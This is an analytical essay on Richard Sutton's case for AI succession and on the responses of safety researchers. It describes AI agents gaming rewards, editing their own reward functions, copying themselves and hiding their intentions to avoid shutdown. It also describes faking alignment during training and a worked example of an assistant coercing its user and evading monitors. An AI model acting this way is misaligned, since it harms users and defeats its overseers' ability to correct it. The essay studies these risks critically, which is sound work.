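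Sutton could answer that AIs of similar strength would keep each other in check, as countries sometimes do. That might keep the peace between AIs, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people, because the AIs could agree among themselves at our expense.

One can expect advanced AI to consist of many agents without sharing Sutton's politics. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also think very general AI may arrive as societies of agents, with abilities beyond those of any single model, but they conclude that people have to learn to govern those societies.

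### The four premises

Sutton's argument that succession will happen is separate from his politics. He gave it to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

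Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, but the argument does not justify full agreement.

The first premise is true, but it isn't enough. Countries with very different worldviews have agreed to ban particular things, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Preventing succession would require a much narrower agreement than one on how to run the world, though it would have to last a long time and be hard to cheat on.

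The second premise depends on the word "eventually". When Sutton restated the argument in Beijing in June 2026, he said the discovery might come quickly or slowly, but somebody somewhere would make it. This is likely if research continues, but a pause could still be useful, because delaying the discovery by thirty years would leave thirty more years to prepare.

The third premise is the most likely to be true. Computers surpassed the best human players at chess and Go without slowing down at the human level, and nothing in physics limits intelligence to what a brain the size of ours can achieve.

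The fourth premise is much shakier. Humans dominate other animals largely because of intelligence, but the most intelligent humans don't run the world. Power also depends on things like law, money, loyalty and who commands the army. A very large gap in intelligence might well overcome all of these, as it did between humans and chimpanzees. Even so, power could go to the AIs' owners instead of the AIs, at least for a while. The premise also fits awkwardly with decentralized cooperation, because if power keeps going to the most intelligent agent, it may not stay decentralized.

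The conclusion covers very different futures. In one, people gradually improve their own minds and remain in charge, and in another, machines with unrelated goals push them aside. Many people who would welcome the first would be horrified by the second.

### The age of design

Sutton thinks all this looks different from "the point of view of the universe". He divides cosmic history into the ages of particles, stars, replicators and design. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have a child. A designed thing, such as a building or a phone, exists first in somebody's mind, and people can improve it much faster than a replicator.

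At the Fangtang Forum in Beijing in June 2026, Sutton acknowledged that other animals design a little. Chimpanzees, for example, strip the side shoots off twigs to fish for termites. He said humans are special because they take design much further, and that the furthest it can go is designing things that can themselves design. He described humanity as a catalyst or midwife for this last age, according to the edited transcript in 新浪网's *关于AI未来，图灵奖得主萨顿与人文学者项飙的一场激辩* (2026).

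Today's AI doesn't fit this scheme well. Sutton told Patel that designed intelligence is intelligence "that we do understand how it works", but developers create their models through training and understand only parts of the result. The agents Sutton wants would learn even more for themselves, and "The Bitter Lesson" advises researchers against building their own understanding of a problem into a system. He could reply that people will understand the learning algorithm, if not everything it learns, but that would be a much weaker kind of design than designing a building.

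The scheme also contains a value judgement. Sutton defines each age by what he finds most interesting in the universe, but the most interesting thing is not always the best one to put in charge.

### From inevitable to good

The abstract for Sutton's talk in Los Angeles on 10 February 2026 restates all three of his arguments. On politics, Sutton writes that we should avoid central control of AI or people that is "based on fear/safety". He then says that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, in which case we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

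Inevitability doesn't support everything that follows the phrase "in which case". Death is inevitable too, and most people still try to put it off. If succession is inevitable, it makes sense to prepare for it, and what we do may still affect when it happens and how well people fare afterwards. Pride would make sense only if the result were good, and inevitability doesn't show that. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI lab who believes that superintelligence is unstoppable and will permanently disempower humanity. That person accepts roughly Sutton's forecast but says "It's not my preferred outcome".

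Sutton has other reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that people have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, so succeeding would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's record "far from perfect", which makes him more open to change. People can fully accept his forecast and still reject these reasons for finding succession acceptable.

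Sutton is less clear about the size of the risk. In Singapore he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", but three months later he told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes. He doesn't seem to have said how likely the bad ones are. The four premises don't provide a probability either. They are about who will have power, not how they will use it, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone could accept all four.

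### AIs as children

Sutton told Patel that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to decide that they aren't us and be horrified.

Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and people would be right to worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most of humanity already has little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. That is true, but succession could leave people with even less.

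When Sutton said he was open to change, Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. A Russian in 1900 who was unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what would replace him. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first". He thinks people should concentrate on their own lives and families, since they have more control over those and will come into conflict if they all try to steer the world's future. But many people want their grandchildren to be alive and free, which is a goal for both their families and the world's future.

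Patel then used the comparison with children himself, saying that good parents try to give their son decent values in case he becomes president, without deciding that he must. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents teach honesty without having settled what true morality is, and that developers could likewise teach an AI to be honest and refuse harmful requests.

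Sutton more or less accepted this, adding that children will always end up with some values that seem strange to their parents. He also said it was very important that change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and most people have never had the chance to accept or refuse succession.

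### The exchange with Xiang Biao

Sutton came closer to answering this at the Fangtang Forum on 22 June 2026, where he spoke alongside the anthropologist Xiang Biao, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology. He said that individuals have complete control over their own lives and are free to become novelists instead of building AI. In his view, humanity chooses the direction of the universe only collectively, through all these separate decisions, and anyone who tries to take charge of the result will probably make things worse. This fairly describes how markets and languages develop, but people also make collective decisions on purpose, by voting or signing treaties, and Sutton's account leaves very little room for that.

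Xiang "strongly" disagreed that AI is bringing in an age of design. He thinks LLMs are largely a product of the age of replication, because they depend on the huge quantity of text that industrial and bureaucratic societies produce. He suggested that it would be much harder to build ChatGPT for a society without writing, where people communicate face to face and meaning depends on the situation. This is a good objection to calling LLMs designed minds, but it doesn't apply to the agents Sutton wants to build, which wouldn't need the text.

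Xiang also argued that an AI that kills someone is far easier to build than one that looks after a person's health. The health agent has to keep track of a whole way of life, while killing is a single goal with an easily measured result. He didn't put it in terms of reinforcement learning, but the point applies there, since an agent learns best when its reward is clear. If Xiang is right, the era of experience could favour weapons over Silver and Sutton's health assistant.

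He doesn't expect AI to replace humanity, because he thinks social tensions will become politically intolerable first and force governments to step in. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons in the 1950s and called for regulators in the United States and China, a United Nations body, and limits that keep AI to particular fields. This directly challenges Sutton's first premise, since rival powers could agree to hold back out of fear of each other without sharing a view of how the world should be run.

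*图灵奖得主vs人类学家* (巩, 2026) reports Sutton's reply that the greatest danger in many past technological revolutions came from a few institutions that used public fear to monopolize the technology. A United Nations regulator could become such an institution. But Xiang had already pointed out that AI and its computing power are mostly concentrated in two countries. Refusing to regulate wouldn't spread them out, so Sutton would still need a way to reach the decentralized world he wants.

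## How AI safety researchers responded

No AI safety researcher seems to have replied to the Beijing keynote, probably because its text isn't public. Some responded to other versions of Sutton's argument. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, published a long critique of Silver and Sutton's essay in April 2025, about six weeks before the conference. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to Sutton's interview with Patel that autumn. Yoshua Bengio also gave a keynote at the conference's opening, but nothing suggests he meant it as a reply to Sutton.

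### The essay's safety proposal

Silver and Sutton want users to be able to steer an agent towards almost any goal, which a single fixed reward such as profit wouldn't allow. They suggest that a second neural network should produce the reward. It would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and output one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, a very simple version might be

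$$r = w_1 \times \text{sleep} + w_2 \times \text{steps} - w_3 \times \text{resting heart rate}.$$

The agent learns to maximise the return from $r$. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and a second process adjusts the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ to raise that satisfaction. If the user complains of exhaustion, the weight on steps might fall. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. This is useful because occasional reports from the user can guide a lot of learning from signals that arrive all day.

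"Welcome to the Era of Experience," by David Silver and Sutton, acknowledges that agents that learn from their own experience would increase some risks. An agent that works alone for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But the paper also expects safety benefits. The agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behavior. Trial and error could often correct a bad reward function, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Physical experiments also take time, so learning from them might put a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. The paper adds that none of this guarantees perfect alignment.

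Waiting for results in the physical world does slow progress in drug trials and robotics, but much less in software and mathematics. AlphaProof, for example, never had to wait for anything physical. The claim about correction matters more, and it assumes that the agent will let people correct it.

### Byrnes on what the rewards would produce

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with much of the essay. He too expects the most powerful AI to consist of reinforcement learning agents rather than LLMs, and thinks it will probably need long-term goals. He estimates that more than 90% of alignment researchers work on LLMs, so on this point he is closer to Sutton than to most of his colleagues. But he rejects the idea that Silver and Sutton have even a rough plan for making such agents safe.

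One problem is *specification gaming*, in which the reward function gives a high score to behavior its designers didn't want. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because that scored more points than following the course.

Another is *goal misgeneralization*, which involves the estimate $V$ that an agent learns in temporal-difference learning. The agent judges a new plan by the reward it has learned to expect, because the actual reward only comes afterwards. If the plan is unlike anything the agent has tried, the estimate may be badly wrong. The next reward usually corrects it, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function.

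Byrnes thinks people show this clearly. Many avoid an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though their brain's reward system would rate the drug very highly. Some alcoholics in effect edit their own reward function by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. We are glad when people do this, but a programmer who wrote a reward function to control an agent would be alarmed if the agent edited it.

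In the fitness example, the agent could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner, or copy itself and collect money around the world because extra copies and money might help it teach.

Silver had suggested on a podcast that an AI which responded to human distress would stop making paperclips once people became upset, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent could also get a better score by forcing people to send happier signals. He also doesn't think bi-level optimisation helps. He calls the available reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a sophisticated way of choosing between them is no use if they all lead to dangerous behavior.

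Byrnes gives examples of dangerous reward functions and offers to find the flaw in any that others propose. This is a good reason to think nobody has a safe one yet, but it doesn't show that every possible reward function is dangerous, and Byrnes himself believes a safe one probably exists.

### An illustration with user ratings

Suppose an assistant's only reward is a weekly rating out of 10 from its user, and that it gets a 7 for helping honestly and a 10 for pressuring the user, say by threatening to delete their files. An agent that has discovered both options and maximises reward will choose pressure. Bi-level optimisation could make this worse, because it adjusts the weights towards whatever raised the user's rating and would treat a 10 as a success.

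Suppose the developers monitor the assistant, catch pressure with probability $q$, and change the rating to 0 whenever they catch it. Pressure is then worth $10(1-q)$ on average, so honest help is better if $q$ is above 0.3. If the developers catch a clumsy early version half the time, pressure is worth only 5, so the assistant learns to help and looks aligned. If a later version hides its behavior better and $q$ falls to 0.1, pressure is worth 9, so the assistant threatens its user even though it has the same goal as before.

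A harsher penalty helps a little. If the developers rate each case they catch −10, honest help is worth more than pressure whenever $q$ is above 0.15. At 0.1, though, pressure is still worth 8.

This assumes that the agent optimizes only for ratings and will discover that threats work. A real agent might never try threats, or might learn a lasting, general aversion to them. Much of the dispute is about how likely either outcome is for an agent much more capable than any today.

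### Why he expects debugging to fail

Developers already deal with specification gaming by trial and error. They train an agent and watch what it does. If it misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well now and will keep working for a while.

Byrnes expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate it. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to switch it off will plan around that, by hiding its intentions and copying itself somewhere they can't reach. Until then, the agents would become steadily more impressive and profitable, whether or not anyone had made progress on alignment. There might be warning signs, such as an agent that tried and failed to deceive its developers, but he expects developers to train away the visible behavior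 and conclude that they have solved the problem.

One possible fix is to reward only short-term results. Researchers at Google DeepMind, where Silver then worked, have studied one such method, MONA. Byrnes thinks it might well reduce the danger, but only by giving up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton present as a main advantage of their agents. He points out that the MONA researchers want to avoid effective strategies that people can't understand, which Silver and Sutton describe as a goal.

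### Objections and replies

The longest exchange under Byrnes's critique was about whether companies could build very capable agents without first solving this problem. A commenter argued that specification gaming damages capabilities as well as safety, because an agent whose reward depends on how good its research papers look will write papers that look good but are wrong. Companies would have to fix that before their agents became extremely powerful, and the fix might also help with alignment. AlphaZero avoided the problem because it played games in which it couldn't cheat.

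Byrnes answered with the example of a reward button. The owner tells an agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only once the money is in the bank and has passed some checks. The owner doesn't need to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would be very useful until it became able to seize the button. Byrnes compared this arrangement to getting someone addicted to a drug that only you can make, and then telling them what to do.

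Byrnes thinks the button would fail for alignment research because the agent would learn to write arguments that convince people, and researchers have disagreed for years about which arguments are right. The commenter replied that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and called this their biggest disagreement. Byrnes is convincing about profit, which is fairly easy to check. Alignment research is a harder case for both of them, since people can check some of it by experiment but can't safely test whether a much more capable system would turn against humans.

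Another objection was that an agent would form its values while it was still too weak to coerce anyone. Its early attempts would earn bad ratings, so it would learn that coercion is bad. Byrnes replied that a chess program also learns early on that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one still discovers when to sacrifice it. This matters especially for Sutton's plans, because an agent that never stops learning can unlearn what it learned when it was weak. But Byrnes accepted that continual learning would correct most cases of goal misgeneralization, since an agent that acts on a wrong estimate soon finds out. The exceptions are irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids.

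Another commenter expected debugging to work in every case that developers test and then fail in extreme ones. Someone else replied that the important question was how capable AI would be when debugging failed. According to this reply, an early failure would force companies to invest in alignment, and by the time of a late one, AI might already be doing alignment research. The dangerous time for a failure would be in between, when AI could speed up AI research but couldn't yet be relied on to do alignment research.

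### What human data does for alignment

Sutton's critics think that human data, which he sees mainly as a limit on what AI can do, is also one reason today's models are fairly safe.

By learning to predict human text, an LLM also picks up human habits, most of them decent, without anyone having to write a reward for them. Byrnes argues that a pure reinforcement learning agent would learn the same facts about people without adopting their habits. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but it doesn't come to feel that one ought to queue. Most people do feel something like that, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward system. Nobody knows how to write those drives as code, and without them he expects an agent to be kind only when kindness serves its goals.

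Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, comes to a similar view from the study of LLMs. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current LLMs "pretty well aligned". He doesn't discuss Sutton, but his essay bears directly on the move from human data to experience. At the beginning of 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources:

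| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Training on human data alone | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character the model learned from its data | 10–15% |
| Large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% |

By the time of the essay, he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had stayed predictors even at very large scale. He still considered long tasks the most worrying source. An AI that runs a company for years does better if it gathers money and influence, so training rewards it for seeking power. It also needs stable long-term goals, which give it a reason to fake good behavior during training so that nobody changes them. Its results then no longer show what its goals are, and training stops correcting them.

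Hubinger wrote that developers had barely encountered this problem because they had done little training of this kind. That is probably less true a year later. His argument also implies that the danger doesn't depend on whether Sutton is right about LLMs. A company that starts with an LLM and trains it on enough experience could end up with the kind of agent Byrnes describes.

Human data also has safety drawbacks. Hubinger thinks some of current models' more theatrical misbehavior, such as blackmail, comes from fiction about AI. But he notes that misaligned models have so far been easy to detect, partly because they write out their reasoning in words. Silver and Sutton expect agents to stop thinking in human language, which would make reading their reasoning a less useful check.

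Hubinger personally estimates the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, though he judges current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026). His estimate covers AI in general, not Sutton's kind of agent in particular.

### Bengio and the "Scientist AI"

Beijing Daily names Bengio as a keynote speaker but doesn't report what he said. Three days earlier, he had launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build his alternative to AI agents (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*), so he probably talked about that. If so, he and Sutton, both Turing laureates, recommended nearly opposite things on the same morning.

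In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that AI companies' focus on general-purpose agents could lead to anything from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that tries to explain the world and has no goals to pursue in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so the system wouldn't confidently pick one theory when several fit.

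In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) also proposed using such a system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm and let the agent proceed only if the risk was low. In the rating example, the guardrail would not be rewarded for a score of 10, so it would have no incentive to approve the threat.

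In the abstract for *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, Bengio writes that deception and self-preservation become more common as AIs get better at reasoning and planning. Like Sutton, he compares learning from experience to raising a child or a young animal, but he finds the comparison worrying. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos* that a cute baby tiger may grow up friendly or dangerous, and its owner can't tell which.

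Sutton's technical argument suggests an objection to the Scientist AI. If an AI has to act to find out what its actions do, a system that only observes will learn less. People could run the experiments it proposed, but that would be slower. A company could also turn a good question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. A guardrail would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to spot the dangerous ones, which is hardest when the agent is very capable. Still, unlike Silver and Sutton's plan, the proposal would reduce the number of systems that have a motive to deceive people.

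### Replies on succession

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Mowshowitz (2025) thinks Sutton may be right that AI would benefit from learning continually in the real world, but finds it absurd to claim, as Sutton does, that LLMs aren't intelligent and have no goals. On succession, he agrees with Sutton that a future dominated by AI could be good or bad and that people should deliberately steer towards a good one. But he doesn't accept that such a future is the only option, or that humans will never be able to coordinate. This challenges the first of Sutton's four premises.

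Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A reader of Mowshowitz's post noted that the goals don't have to be the agent's own, so an intelligent servant is possible. If that is right, the most intelligent agents needn't be the ones in charge.

Byrnes responded to an earlier talk in which Sutton asked whether AIs were really threatening us, since "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes answered that Sutton's own essay predicts how future AIs will behave by reasoning about their algorithms, and that one can reason about their motives in the same way. He added that the Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have gained by trading with the people there, but gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land and goods. Working adults, by contrast, could take everything their retired parents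 own but don't, because they care about them. Byrnes wants AI to care about people in the same way, and thinks this takes technical work that hasn't been done.

Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two choices. Either people build superintelligence as fast as possible, or a permanent world dictatorship prevents anyone from ever building it. Byrnes calls this a false dichotomy, because people could also try to build a superintelligence that treats them well. He doesn't think Sutton wants humans to die out, but suspects that Sutton sees extinction as a lesser evil than the dictatorship.

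### Sutton's answers

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X that April, and Byrnes answered with a thread. In his later talks and interviews, Sutton seems to have responded to his critics mainly on political grounds. According to 李, he told the Shanghai conference in September 2025 that fears of unemployment, bias and human extinction were driving the push for strict control and goal alignment, and that people often exaggerate such fears. Those remarks concern the critics' conclusion and don't address their argument about rewards.

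Sutton's proposal to build a world in which cooperation is rational for AIs comes closer to a real answer, because it doesn't require anyone to write a perfect reward function. Byrnes had already criticised this idea in April, arguing that an agent that cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%. People often cooperate even then, out of habit or conscience, but Byrnes attributes that to social drives that an experiential agent would lack. Sutton would therefore have to ensure that cooperation benefits the agent in nearly every situation that matters, including those where it could take over and nobody could stop it.
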